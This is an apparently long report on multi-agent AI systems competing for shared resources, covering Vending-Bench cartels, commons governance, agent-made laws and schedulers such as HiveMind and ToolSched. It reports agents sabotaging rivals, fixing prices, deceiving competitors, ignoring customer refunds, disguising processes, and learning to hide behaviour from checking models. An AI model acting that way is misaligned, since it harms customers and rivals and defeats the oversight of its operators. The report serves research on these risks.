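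Anderson expects that rewarding each agent for its own contribution would encourage agents to claim credit falsely and to hide their work so that others can't take it over. It can even reward sabotage. Suppose two agents each complete ten items. If the reward depends on an agent's share of the output, an agent that halves the other's output raises its own share from 50% to 67%.

A developer can avoid this by rewarding each agent for the difference between what the group achieved and what it would have achieved without that agent. Honest work then earns 20 − 10 = 10. After the sabotage, the group completes 15 items, but the other agent would have completed 10 without the saboteur, so the saboteur earns only 5. It is hard to estimate what would have happened without each agent, and doing so may require running the task again.

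Competitive training, in which agents try to make money at each other's expense, could teach them to exploit rivals directly. Anderson warns that using another model to check for such behaviour won't be enough as long as the behaviour is profitable, because agents may learn to hide it.

### Competing for the same customers

The best-known evidence about business rivalry comes from Vending-Bench, a test by the company Andon Labs. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, managing stock, prices and suppliers. In Arena mode, several models run machines at the same location and compete for customers. They can email, trade with and pay each other. Each model's score is the money it has left at the end.

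In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a price-fixing cartel in a test run by Andon Labs. Inc. quoted the company as also finding "deception of other players." Its later findings from this and related tests were mixed.

| Model | What Andon Labs found |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview | Deception and attempts to gain power over others |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Fewer price cartels, no deception or power-seeking, and lower earnings |
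| Claude Fable 5 | Deceptive bargaining and power-seeking again, and price collusion |
| Claude Opus 5 | Almost no refunds to customers |

The cartels are a different kind of failure from the lies and threats. Five firms sharing a market have the same payoffs as the five agents sharing a service. If the firms cut their sales from 10 units to 6, they all gain as the agents did, but their customers pay 6 per unit instead of 2. In a price cartel, rivals restrain themselves at the expense of outsiders, so training that makes agents better at sharing a commons could also make them better at fixing prices.

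Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no deception or power-seeking, but Opus 4.8 still formed price cartels, though less often. Anderson is therefore only partly right that the lies, cartels and threats disappeared once Anthropic left business and adversarial training out of the model. According to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, Anthropic had itself linked that training to misbehaviour.

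*Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of Anthropic's system card for the model, reports that the model did somewhat worse in adversarial situations after the change and attributes this to the missing training. Agents trained on the summed reward in Trust-and-Split had a similar weakness.

The comparison is confounded because Anthropic also trained Opus 4.8 to follow its constitution, a set of principles for the model's behaviour. The improvement also did not last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a model that planned to make a competitor dependent on its supplies so it could dictate the competitor's prices. When it competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to propose fixing prices. Anthropic may have brought back similar training, or other training may teach the same habits.

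The results for Opus 5 suggest that such behaviour isn't necessary for success. TechFeed reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished a July 2026 Arena round with about $7,400 and Opus 5 with about $7,000. Over six runs, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Sol refunded customers $655 and Opus 5 refunded $8.54. Sol's refunds averaged about $109 a run, which is small compared with its final balance. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens, since there was no clear penalty. Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs* likewise reports that GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena without deception.

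### From small networks to language models

Small networks and language models both became greedy when trained only on their own rewards, even though they start out differently. Small networks have no initial leaning toward cooperation, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes language models as surprisingly cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma, although GPT-4 switched to permanent defection after a single bad experience.

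The agents in the apple field needed hundreds of episodes to discover that removing a rival was useful, but a language model can work that out from a description of its situation. The Claude agents in Anthropic's backend experiment began to sabotage each other within a single four-hour episode. However, most deployed models don't keep learning from rewards as they work, so a group of them on a shared server won't gradually learn to exhaust its resources, as the apple pickers did, unless a developer uses records of their work for further training.

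The link between network size and aggression probably doesn't carry over either. In Gathering, a larger network helped an agent aim, but stopping a rival's process takes only one command. Perolat and colleagues also point out that their agents couldn't bargain or appeal to an authority. Language models can do both, which gives them better ways to share and to cheat, as the scissors trick showed.

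None of the small agents had a self-maintenance objective. A removed agent came back after a short time, having lost only the apples it could have picked while it was away, and the attacker earned no reward for the hit itself. The agents learned to attack because removing a rival left more apples for them. If language-model agents kill each other's processes, their training rewards could explain it as well as a wish to survive could.

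## Can agents make and keep their own rules for sharing?

The small networks in the apple field could only pick apples or remove each other. Language-model agents can also talk, write rules and vote on them, so they have a way to share a resource without fighting over it. Many fishing and farming communities have managed shared resources under their own rules for generations, and research on them offers a guide to what agents would need to do the same.

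### What lasting commons have in common

In *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom (2009) recalls looking for the specific rules that separate successful commons from failed ones. The case studies contained 27 kinds of rule about who may use a resource and 112 about what they may take, but no particular rule was associated with success in every setting. The lasting systems shared some broader features, which Ostrom called design principles. The table pairs each principle with a possible equivalent for agents sharing one machine or account.

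| Principle | Among people | Among agents |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends | Each agent has an identity that it cannot fake, and the shared quota is separate from others |
| Fitted rules | Rules suit local conditions, and people benefit in proportion to what they put in | A limit on calls follows the reset time, and a limit on memory follows how long agents hold it |
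| Participation | Most people affected by the rules can help change them | Agents, or the users they work for, can propose limits and vote on them |
| Monitoring | Users, or people answerable to them, watch the resource and who takes what | Every agent can read accurate logs of use and remaining capacity |
| Graduated sanctions | Penalties start very low and grow with repeated violations | A warning comes first, then a slower rate, then suspension |
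| Dispute resolution | Users can settle conflicts quickly and cheaply | A person or a neutral agent can decide whose process runs |
| Recognition of rights | The government accepts that users may make their own rules | The operator leaves the agents' rules in place unless they do harm |
| Nested layers | Local groups work within larger ones | Agents on one machine set rules within the limits of the whole account |

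Ostrom cites a review of more than 100 studies, two-thirds of which confirm that robust systems have most of these features and failed ones do not. Of 25 farmer-run irrigation systems, 18 performed well, a higher share than among government-run systems. Both findings come from comparing existing communities, though, and a community whose members get on well may find it easier both to make rules and to conserve water.

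Ostrom's team found no community that relied on the threat of permanently returning to overuse after one defection, although that threat can sustain cooperation in theory. It would also be a bad choice for agents that make mistakes, because a single accident would trigger it, whereas graduated sanctions let the group recover. If each of five agents accidentally takes too much in 1% of rounds, the group has only a 30% chance of getting through 24 rounds without an accident.

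### Talk, fines and both

Ostrom also studied these questions in the laboratory. Eight people divided tokens between an investment with a fixed return and a shared pool that paid less per token as the total grew. The game has the same structure as the earlier example of five agents sharing a service. The group does best with 36 tokens in the pool, but at the Nash equilibrium it puts in 64 and gets only about 40% of the possible surplus. Players who could not communicate put in more than 64.

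Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, compared groups that could talk, groups that could penalise each other, and groups that could do both. Talk reduced overuse and raised the players' joint earnings, although standard theory predicts that it will change nothing, because the players still choose in private and nobody enforces their promises. Penalties without talk were much less useful, because the players spent much of their gains on punishing each other. Groups that talked and then chose their own penalties did best. Later experiments also favoured talk, according to *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010), which lists bandwidth among the resources that users can sometimes manage themselves.

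People may feel bound by a promise they have just made face to face, but it is less clear that agents do. The Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent that promised to catch nothing and then took five fish evidently did not. But agents can write an agreement as a program that carries out its terms automatically, so the group does not have to rely on promises.

### Laws written in Python

Rehm's GovSim-SelfGovern is a version of the shared fishery in which agents make their own laws. After each round's catch, the five agents talk and may each propose one law as a short Python program. A law can cap catches, penalise agents that exceed the cap, move resources between members' savings and a common treasury, or remove a member.

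The simulator first runs the law on a copy of the game. If the law breaks a basic constraint, for example by creating resources from nothing, its author sees the error and can revise it up to twice. Before voting, the agents see a one-sentence summary and a list of the law's immediate effects. A law that wins a majority runs automatically every round until the agents repeal or amend it.

Each agent needs seven fish a round, so the group needs 35. Rehm tested three levels of supply, with eight models and five runs per model at each level. The table shows how often the group lasted all 12 rounds without any agent starving.

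| Supply | Sustainable catch per round | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Duress | Falls from 50 to 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal scarcity | Falls from 50 to 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

Under duress, the early surplus is just large enough to cover the later shortage if the agents save it. Under fatal scarcity, fishing alone cannot feed all five agents to the end, though 28 fish a round would feed four.

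The benefit of laws under abundance is plausible but not well established. In the 40 matched pairs of runs, 12 groups survived only with laws and 3 only without them. If laws made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur 3.5% of the time (p = .035), but Rehm made six such comparisons, and correcting for that raises the p-value to .211. The effect also differed between models. With laws, Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from no successes in five runs to four, while Mistral Small 4 fell from three to one.

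Under fatal scarcity, letting the models reason at length before they proposed and voted raised survival without starvation from 2.5% to 27.5%. Starting the treasury with 100 units produced the same increase. But this measure counts a group as successful even if it deliberately removes members, as long as nobody starves. All 11 successful groups with extended reasoning removed members, while ten of the 11 successful groups that started with 100 units kept all five members.

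A treasury of 100 units made the problem much easier. Once the lake had shrunk, the group was short seven fish a round, so the treasury could cover the gap for 14 rounds, longer than the game lasted. But the agents still had to pass a law to share it out and avoid overfishing, and 29 of the 40 groups failed. All 11 successes came from three of the eight models.

### Why the laws failed at the vote

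The agents often proposed removing members but rarely agreed to it. In the runs without extended reasoning or a treasury, about one proposal in six would have immediately removed a named member. Only 1.6% of these passed, compared with 35% of proposed laws that capped catches.

Self-interest is part of the reason. In seven of the eight models, agents were less likely to vote for a removal law they had written if a preview showed that it would remove them rather than a peer. Qwen 3.5 122B agents approved their own laws 85% of the time when a peer would be removed and 3% of the time when they would be removed themselves.

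But the agents that a law would have spared rarely supported it either. Under fatal scarcity, they voted yes 18% of the time, compared with 6% for the agents it would have removed. Some of the votes against may have been sensible. Of the 118 proposals that named victims under fatal scarcity, 91 would have removed at least two members, although a healthy lake could feed four. A badly overfished lake feeds fewer, so some of the larger cuts may have been necessary.

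Only one of those 91 passed. The comments in its program described a fair lottery, but the code ranked members by how long they had been in the game. It removed four of the five agents, including its author, and three of those four had voted for it. Their group was also the only one of the 40 to reach the end without starvation.

Rehm then took a real law from one run and varied when it would remove an agent. In one version, the removal happened at once and the ballot named the victim. In the other, it happened only if the stock later fell below a certain level, so the list of effects showed nobody leaving. The immediate version won 8% of votes and the deferred version 55%. Two-thirds of the agents voting on the deferred version mentioned the removal in their reasons, so they had not simply missed it. When Rehm showed agents the full code instead of a summary, approval of both versions fell,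 but the gap remained.

A follow-up separated the victim's name from the timing.

| | Victim named | Victim not named |
|---|---|---|
| Removal now | 9% | 15% |
| Removal later | 33% | 55% |

Timing affected approval more than naming the victim did. When removal was deferred, naming the victim cut approval by 39 percentage points if the victim was the voter, but by only 5.5 points if it was another agent. People often accept a general rule more easily before they know whom it will hurt, and the agents seem to have done the same.

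The preference for deferred laws is less inconsistent than it looks, because a law that might remove someone later is less harmful than one that certainly removes someone now. Across all of Rehm's runs, the agents passed 66 laws with deferred removals, and the group later removed a member in only 24 of those cases. Under fatal scarcity, all seven groups that made their first removal by round three finished without starvation, but only one of the six that waited until round seven or later did. The early and late groups may have differed in other ways, but a law that takes effect only when the lake is nearly empty probably comes too late.

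The framing that moved agents' acceptance of their own removal from 2.5% to 91% was also stronger than Rehm's phrase "a single sentence" suggests. Each version was a short paragraph, and the one that produced 91% praised cooperation, endorsed removal when survival required it, and promised that sacrifice would be rewarded. Rehm therefore treats its effect as an upper bound. With no added paragraph, agents accepted their own removal 34% of the time under fatal scarcity.

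Information about procedure influenced the agents more than information about harm. Approval fell by 10 points when they were told that a removed peer would not survive, and by 28 when they were told that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning. Those requirements are close to Ostrom's graduated sanctions. The law on the ballot met none of them, and the peer it targeted had done nothing wrong. Ostrom's design principles include penalties for members who break rules, but they don't cover whom to remove when everyone has behaved well.

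When one agent could enact laws without a vote, only 15% of groups survived without starvation, and all six successes came from two models. The sole lawmakers passed fewer laws than the voting groups did, so the result may reflect how little they legislated as much as how they used their power.

### Leaders without the power to enforce

A group can also elect a leader whom each member is free to ignore. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), candidates in the fishery propose plans before each catch, and the other agents elect one candidate as leader. All agents then decide privately how much to take. Only the leader sees how much each agent actually caught, and it may lie when it reports these figures to the group.

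Across three models, groups with elected leaders caught 55.4% more fish than leaderless groups and survived 128.6% longer. The table shows results for groups of eight GPT-4o agents, which were told to be truthful and ran for at most six cycles.

| Leader | Average cycles survived | Groups surviving all six |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 0% |
| Elected | 4.5 | 63% |
| Fixed, told to value the group's gain as well as its own | 5.8 | 90% |
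| Fixed, told to put the group first | 5.2 | 80% |
| Fixed, told to favour its own gain | 3.2 | 40% |
| Fixed, told to outdo the others | 1.1 | 0% |

Agents did better under a good permanent leader than with elections, so voting helped mainly by keeping bad leaders out. Candidates told to outdo the others often got no votes.

The comparison with leaderless groups probably overstates the benefit of leadership itself, because a leader's plan reaches the group before the first catch, while leaderless agents talk only afterwards. In a larger test with 20 GPT-4.1 agents, every leaderless group emptied the lake in the first cycle. The plan may also help mainly by giving everyone the same catch target, which was enough for several models to avoid collapse in the original fishery. Faulkner and colleagues could test this by showing a leaderless group the same plan without attributing it to anyone.

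### Norms and imitation

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* sets a harder problem, because its agents must work out from results how their effort affects their payoff. They can give up some of their payoff to punish a peer, learn from those who earn more, and vote on a norm in ordinary language, such as a promise to preserve the lake, though nothing forces them to obey it.

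The researchers removed the vote, the information about peers' success, or both. Groups that could only vote lasted an average of 27 rounds out of a possible 50. Those that could only learn from successful peers lasted 18, and those that could do neither lasted 16. Imitation may have helped so little because an agent that copies the highest earner could be copying one that overfishes.

Voting worked much better for some models than others. With only a vote, GPT-4o groups lasted 17 rounds, while groups of the other two models averaged 32. A norm can also be too strict. A run ended when the first agent starved, and some groups that started with altruistic beliefs starved in a rich lake because they caught too little.

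The evidence on punishment comes mostly from simpler agents that follow fixed rules. When the researchers turned punishment off halfway through a run, those agents' cooperation quickly collapsed. The researchers did not repeat this test with language models, so the study does not show how much punishment contributed to their cooperation.

*MASTOC-LLM*, a simulation in CoMSES Net's online library, tests whether agents will invent monitoring and graduated sanctions without prompting. Three agents graze cows on shared grass, and each can add a cow, remove one or do nothing. Preliminary runs with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and a version of DeepSeek R1 produced four recurring kinds of collapse, called Cooperative Paralysis, Defection Cascade, Overshoot-Panic and Hybrid Architecture Failure. Their timing varied with the agents' memory, their communication and the models' later training.

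CoMSES Net doesn't report how often these patterns occur, so they show only that such groups can fail. The agents also cannot fine or exclude anyone. They can complain or retaliate by adding cows, which damages the grass for everybody. If they failed to develop graduated sanctions under these conditions, that would be little evidence of whether they would use a proper penalty if they had one.

### What agents cannot supply themselves

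Self-rule has looked most useful when there was enough for everyone and the agents had to agree on a limit. But the simulations gave the agents several things they might not have on a real machine.

The agents in GovSim-SelfGovern have fixed identities. Each has one vote, and members can leave the group but no new ones can join. On a real machine, an agent that can start copies of itself could add four voters to a group of five and outvote the other four members by five to four. The mathematics agents that disguised their processes would also have been hard to fine. An operator therefore has to issue identities and decide which agents may vote.

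Agents also need records they can trust. Rehm searched for a false message that would make Qwen 3.5 Flash approve a harmful removal when fish were plentiful. The most effective message was presented as an official correction and claimed that the lake was failing and that the victim had agreed to leave. It raised approval from 3 votes in 40 to 37. The test used one small model and a message designed to fool it, but an agent that can edit the shared log could try the same thing. The law that promised a lottery shows that even honest voters may approve something different from what they read. Usage figures should come from the system that measures use, and voters should see what a law would do in several possible situations as well as the present one.

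Rules also need enforcement. In GovSim-SelfGovern, the simulator carries out every law, and no agent can bypass it. On a shared server, a program outside the agents' control would have to enforce the rules. Otherwise an agreement depends on goodwill, as the truces in Anthropic's migration test did. The agents in that test also often asked a human to step in.

Making rules also uses up the resource the agents are trying to save. Proposing and voting take two model calls per agent, so 20 agents need 40 calls for one vote, before any discussion. If they share a limit of 60 calls a minute and vote every minute, only 20 calls are left for work. A group should therefore vote on rules that last for hours or days, and let software apply them.

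An operator who provides identities, records and enforcement could also set the limits. Letting agents vote is worthwhile mainly when they have information the operator lacks, such as which job can wait until tonight. GovSim-SelfGovern does not test this advantage, because every agent needs seven fish and the simulator already contains that number.

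## Which quotas, queues and schedulers limit contention?

Engineers have long set limits for ordinary programs that share a server, and most of their methods also work for agents. How well these methods limit contention depends largely on what an agent does when the service rejects its request.

### How retries make a shortage worse

Suppose 20 agents together make 100 new calls a second to a service that can handle 60. The service rejects 40 calls in the first second, and the agents repeat each of them one second later. The service then receives 140 calls and rejects 80, and the load keeps growing by 40 calls every second. After a minute, the service receives 2,500 calls a second and accepts only 2.4% of them.

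If refusals take no work, the agents still get 60 calls a second through. But Google's *Handling Overload* points out that refusing a very simple request can take almost as much work as answering it. If each refusal takes a tenth of the work of a successful call, the service in this example accepts fewer calls each second than it did the second before, and after eight seconds it does nothing but refuse calls.

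A much smaller excess can start the same process. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* describes a server that can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. Retries add 100 requests a second, then 200, then 300, and the server may eventually crash, which shifts its load to other servers. If only a tenth of the servers are healthy, traffic may have to fall to about 1,000 requests a second, far below what the system used to handle, before the rest can restart.

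Retries also multiply when several layers of software each retry. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, gives the example of five services in a chain, each of which tries three times, so a failing database at the end receives 3⁵ = 243 times the normal load. With agents, the model, the software around it and the network library might each try three times, which would turn one call into 27. Amazon calls retries "selfish" because a client uses more of the server's time to improve its own chance of success, and the agents that flooded Anthropic's job queue had the same incentive.

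### Why waiting longer is not enough

The usual remedy is backoff, in which a client waits longer after each failure, for example one second, then two, then four. Adding jitter, a random amount of time, to each wait stops clients from all retrying at the same moment.

Backoff works well for short bursts. If the 20 agents normally make 40 calls a second, the service has room for 20 more calls each second, so it can absorb a burst of 120 extra calls in six seconds, as long as the retries are spread out. But if the agents keep making 100 new calls a second, there is no spare room. Backoff then only postpones the 40 excess calls each second, and after ten minutes 24,000 are waiting for another try. Brooker (2022) concludes in *What is Backoff For?* that backoff helps in the long term only if it reduces the total work. The postponed calls can also delay recovery, because the service has to work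 through them once the overload ends.

Brooker's exception applies to some agents. Backoff reduces the total work when there are few clients and each waits for one call to finish before making the next, as an agent does when it needs the model's reply before it can continue. If all 20 agents worked this way, each would slow from five calls a second to three, and the load would not keep growing. The load in the example grows only if agents keep starting new work while earlier calls are failing, perhaps by launching subagents or running many tools in parallel.

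Admission control can end a lasting excess of demand by keeping some work from starting. Since each agent makes five calls a second, the operator can let 12 run and keep eight waiting. If every job needs 3,000 calls, the first 12 finish after 10 minutes and the other eight after 20, for an average of 14. If all 20 ran at three calls a second, they would all finish after 16.7 minutes. Holding eight agents back therefore shortens the average time but makes those eight finish later.

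The order of the queue also matters. Uber describes a method that takes the newest request first under heavy load, because older requests are less likely to succeed in time. That makes sense when people have given up and reloaded the page, but an agent that keeps waiting could be stuck behind newer requests indefinitely.

### What each mechanism assumes of the agent

| Mechanism | What it does | What it assumes |
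|---|---|---|
| Separate workspaces | Gives each agent its own copy of the files | The agent cannot reach other copies, and somebody can merge the results |
| Per-agent quota | Caps what each agent uses | The agent cannot get a second quota by starting a copy or posing as another agent |
| Token bucket | Caps the average rate but allows short bursts | The agent can wait, and bursts from different agents rarely coincide |
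| Additive increase, multiplicative decrease | Raises a limit slowly and cuts it sharply when trouble starts | The agent obeys, if it applies the rule itself |
| Circuit breaker | Stops all calls for a while after many failures | The agent waits instead of looking for a way round |
| Priorities | Serves urgent work first | The agent does not exaggerate its urgency |
| Lock or lease | Lets one agent at a time use something | The agent releases a lock when it finishes, or stops work when its lease expires |

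Agents in separate workspaces can still share a rate limit, and a token bucket is a common way to enforce one. The tokens here are permits to make a call, not the word fragments that models read and write. A bucket holds at most B permits and gains r permits a second. If it contains b permits, then after t seconds without a call it contains

min(B, b + rt)

Each call needs one permit and uses it up. If 20 agents share 60 calls a second, r is 3 for each agent. With B set to 15, an agent that has been idle for five seconds can make 15 calls at once and then three a second, for a total of 45 over ten seconds. But if all 20 agents do this together, they make 300 calls at once, which is five seconds of capacity. Copies of one model often act alike, so their bursts may well coincide. A smaller bucket prevents this but slows down any agent whose work comes in bursts.

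Fixed quotas also waste capacity that can't be saved for later. If ten of the 20 agents are idle, the other ten can still make only 30 calls a second in total, and the remaining 30 go unused.

Additive increase and multiplicative decrease, a method also used to control Internet traffic, adjusts the limit on simultaneous calls to current conditions. For example, a controller might raise the limit by 0.5 each time it finds that replies are quick, and halve it after an error. A limit of eight would then fall to four and need eight increases to recover. If every agent runs its own controller, the halving also makes their shares more equal. When agents with limits of 8 and 2 drop to 4 and 1, the gap shrinks from 6 to 3, and it stays at 3 while both limits rise by equal steps. However, an agent that never halves its limit can take whatever capacity the others give up.

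A circuit breaker acts more abruptly, and if it counts all agents' failures together, one badly behaved agent can cut off the others. Amazon finds that breakers are hard to test and can slow recovery, so it prefers to limit only retries, using a token bucket. If the agents in the first example could make only six retries a second in total, the load would stay at 106 calls a second, but 40 calls a second would fail permanently. That may be acceptable for a web page, but an agent that loses one call can lose hours of work.

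### Deadlock and starvation

Agents can also block each other even when no resource is overloaded. In a deadlock, one agent might hold the GPU while waiting for the test database, while another holds the database and waits for the GPU. Neither can continue until the other releases what it holds.

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested language models on the dining philosophers problem, in which five diners sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. When all five agents acted at once and could not talk, deadlock rates ranged from 25% for GPT-5.2 to 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents that chose at random deadlocked only 13% of the time. The language models probably deadlocked more often because identical agents tend to reach for the same side.

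These rates include groups that ran out of time without a true deadlock, and some agents mostly waited. Gemini 2.5 Flash never deadlocked in 20 runs when the prompt told even-numbered agents to take the right fork first and odd-numbered agents the left. Three rounds of discussion before each move had the same result, but one round barely helped. A scheduler can prevent deadlock by giving an agent either everything it needs at once or nothing.

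Starvation occurs when one agent waits indefinitely while the rest of the system keeps working. Strict priorities cause it whenever urgent work arrives fast enough to use all the capacity. *AgentRM* (2026), a resource manager modelled on operating systems, has separate queues for user messages, subagent work and background tasks. It lowers the priority of long-running tasks but periodically raises it again so that they eventually get a turn.

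An agent can also starve because of a scheduler designed for efficiency. While an agent runs a tool, the model server may keep its earlier text in GPU memory so that it doesn't have to process the text again. The idle agent then occupies memory that other agents are waiting for, though it never asked to hoard anything. Lee, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving*, built a scheduler called Duru that looks for the agents such policies leave behind. It starts from this measure:

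slowdown = (running time + waiting time) / time the agent would need alone

An agent that would need 10 minutes alone, but spends 15 running and 10 waiting, has a slowdown of 2.5. Duru compares this slowdown with what an equal share of the hardware would have allowed, prioritizes the agents furthest behind, and sometimes admits one that the normal rule would keep waiting. This reduced the adjusted slowdown at the 99th percentile, which captures the worst-treated agents, by 44% on average. Duru's total output ranged from 92% to 127% of the output of the leading system Lee and colleagues compared it with.

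### Locks that agents forget, and locks that work

The coding-tool company Cursor tried having agents of equal rank coordinate through a shared file, with a lock that let only one agent change it at a time. Some agents failed while they held the lock, and others changed the file without taking it. Lin reports in *Towards self-driving codebases* that agents also kept the lock too long or forgot to release it, and that more prompting did not help. The output of twenty agents fell to that of between one and three.

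A lease is a lock that expires, so an agent that forgets to release it cannot block the others forever. *AgentRM* applies a similar idea by looking for hung turns that have occupied a slot for more than 30 seconds. A lease may expire while its holder is still working, and if a second agent then starts, both may write to the same file. The storage system therefore has to reject late writes, for example by numbering the leases and accepting changes only from the latest. Software can renew a lease automatically while an agent is running, but renewals should be capped, or the lease of an agent that has forgotten it will keep being renewed.

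Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a simpler scheme that worked well in an Anthropic project. Sixteen agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler, each in its own container with its own copy of the code. To claim a task, an agent added a text file named after the task to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git forced the second to choose another. The agent deleted the file after merging its work.

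These agents mostly needed different locks, unlike the Cursor agents, which all needed the same file. That changed when they began to compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, because this was in effect one huge task. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel with an established compiler and only a random selection of files with the new one. Different agents then found different bugs, so each had separate work.

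The scheme still relies on some cooperation, because Git can stop two agents from claiming the same task but can't stop an agent from working on a task it hasn't claimed. If an agent stopped running before deleting its text file, the task would stay locked until someone removed the file.

### HiveMind: one gate for every model call

On April 15, 2026, HiveMind's developers started 11 coding agents on one Anthropic account. Three failed after connection errors, having used about 45,000 tokens each. Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) argue in *HIVEMIND* that all 11 would have succeeded if they had started five seconds apart, though they did not rerun the agents to check.

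HiveMind is a proxy, a program that sits between the agents and the model provider, so the agents' code does not have to change. It limits how many calls are in progress, tracks the provider's rate limits, and lowers its own limit when calls fail or replies slow down. If at least half of the last 20 requests fail, a circuit breaker refuses all requests for ten seconds and then lets one test request through. Each agent has a token budget. HiveMind issues a warning when the agent has used 85% of it, and at 100% saves the agent's state and stops it. When a call fails for a temporary reason, HiveMind retries it with backoff and jitter, so the only effect on the agent is a longer wait.

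The main tests used a simulated provider and simulated agents that made a fixed series of calls.

| Conditions | Agents | Calls allowed per minute | Agents that failed without HiveMind | Agents that failed with HiveMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added errors | 5 | 50 | 0% | 0% |
| No added errors | 10 | 50 | 100% | 10% |
| No added errors | 20 | 50 | 100% | 10% |
| No added errors | 50 | 50 | 100% | 0% |
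| Imitation of the April incident, 13% errors | 11 | 60 | 73% | 18% |
| Tight limit, 15% errors | 20 | 20 | 100% | 10% |
| Sudden delays | 10 | 60 | 100% | 0% |

In the six scenarios where agents failed without it, HiveMind also cut failed agents' wasted tokens by 48% to 100%. Runs with HiveMind took longer, mainly because agents that would have failed early kept working.

Agyemang and colleagues then switched off one part at a time in the re-creation of the April incident. Seven of the 11 agents failed without retries, but none failed without admission control, because the other parts compensated. With admission control alone, nine failed, since it did nothing about errors from the provider.

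The benefit is probably real, but its size is uncertain. In the separate test of the system's parts, the full system lost none of the 11 agents, although it had earlier lost 18% in the same scenario. It also lost 10% of agents in two scenarios with no added errors, but none in a harder one with 50 agents. These differences suggest that chance strongly influenced individual results.

The study also omits an important comparison, with agents that each retry with random backoff. Agyemang and colleagues object that separate retries would arrive together and trigger the limit again, but the random delays are meant to prevent that. Since retries were the most useful part of HiveMind, ordinary retries might have achieved much of the same improvement. Tests with two real model servers don't settle the question, because the servers queued calls themselves and all ten agents succeeded with or without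 HiveMind. In those tests, the proxy added less than 3 milliseconds per request.

### ToolSched: deciding when commands run

Unlike HiveMind, *ToolSched* (Zou, Gu and colleagues, 2026) manages what agents do on their own machine, by delaying commands. A model waiting for output usually can't distinguish a slow command from one that hasn't started yet, so a scheduler can choose a better moment to run the command.

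The agent must declare how much memory, processor time and disk activity it expects each command to need. ToolSched starts a command only if enough memory is free to cover its expected peak. It is less strict about processors and disks, because overloading those slows commands but rarely makes them fail. It also corrects each estimate using the previous 256 commands. If these typically needed a quarter of the declared memory, it treats a request for 1,000 MB as one for 250 MB. This correction reduced the average error in memory estimates from 420 MB to 43 MB.

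Zou and colleagues tested ToolSched on a machine with only 4 GB of memory, using 75 command-line tasks that the model GLM-5.2 could complete.

| Method | Tasks completed | Total time | Commands per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start everything at once | 64 of 75 | 3,392 seconds | 0.462 |
| Reserve each task's peak need throughout | 75 of 75 | 6,837 seconds | 0.285 |
| ToolSched | 75 of 75 | 3,254 seconds | 0.598 |

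Reserving enough memory for peak use prevented failures but took about twice as long, because most of the reserved memory sat idle. ToolSched avoided both the failures and the delay. But the evidence comes from one small machine and one model, and Zou and colleagues have not yet added statistics from repeated runs.

If memory runs out anyway, ToolSched calculates a score for each running command:

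(memory used − memory declared) / time the command has been running

ToolSched stops the command with the highest score, undoes its changes to files if necessary, and puts it back in the queue with at least twice its declared memory. This gives agents some reason to declare memory accurately, because an agent that declares too much may wait longer, and one that declares too little may start sooner but is more likely to have its command stopped. The correction to declared estimates weakens both effects, though, and if it pools every agent's history, one agent's false estimates also distort the limits for others.

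### Why one quota does not fit all

The same limit can speed up one kind of agent and slow down another. Choi and colleagues tested a rule that allowed only as many tool runs at once as there were processor cores. It made retrieval agents 3.23 times faster on average, because their searches had been competing for the processor. But it made coding agents 2.76 times slower, because they lost more time in the queue than they gained from a less crowded processor.

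An equal division has a similar problem. Choi and colleagues first divided six cores equally among three types of agent, giving two each to web search, retrieval and coding. They then gave web search one core, retrieval three and coding two, and limited how many retrieval tools could run at once. The average time fell by 32%. Retrieval became 5.4 times faster, but web search took 28% longer.

Limiting the use of one resource can also shift contention to another. After Cursor limited its agents' memory use, Lin found that the disk became the bottleneck as hundreds of agents compiled code at the same time.

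### Can agents ration themselves?

An agent knows more about its task than a general scheduler does, so it might be able to budget for itself. In *R³-Bench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving a single model six problems and one shared budget, set at either 20% or 80% of what the model normally used. They also gave the model each problem separately at several budget levels and used the results to calculate the best division of the shared budget.

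The calculated division did better than the models' own in 71 of 72 comparisons and tied in the other. With 20% of its usual budget and no tools, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 2.34 of six mathematics problems on average, while the calculated division would have solved 3.94. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because the calculation uses results that the model could not have known in advance. But at the 80% budget without tools, giving each problem a sixth of the budget also beat the model's own choices for several of the six models (the paper gives three in one place and four in another).

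Models tended to divide their budget according to the order of the problems. At the 20% budget, the first problem took 21% to 53% of the output, compared with 17% under an equal split. With tools, several models most often missed a solvable problem because they had used the budget on others. GPT-5.5 and Hy-3 never substantially changed strategy in response to what they learned.

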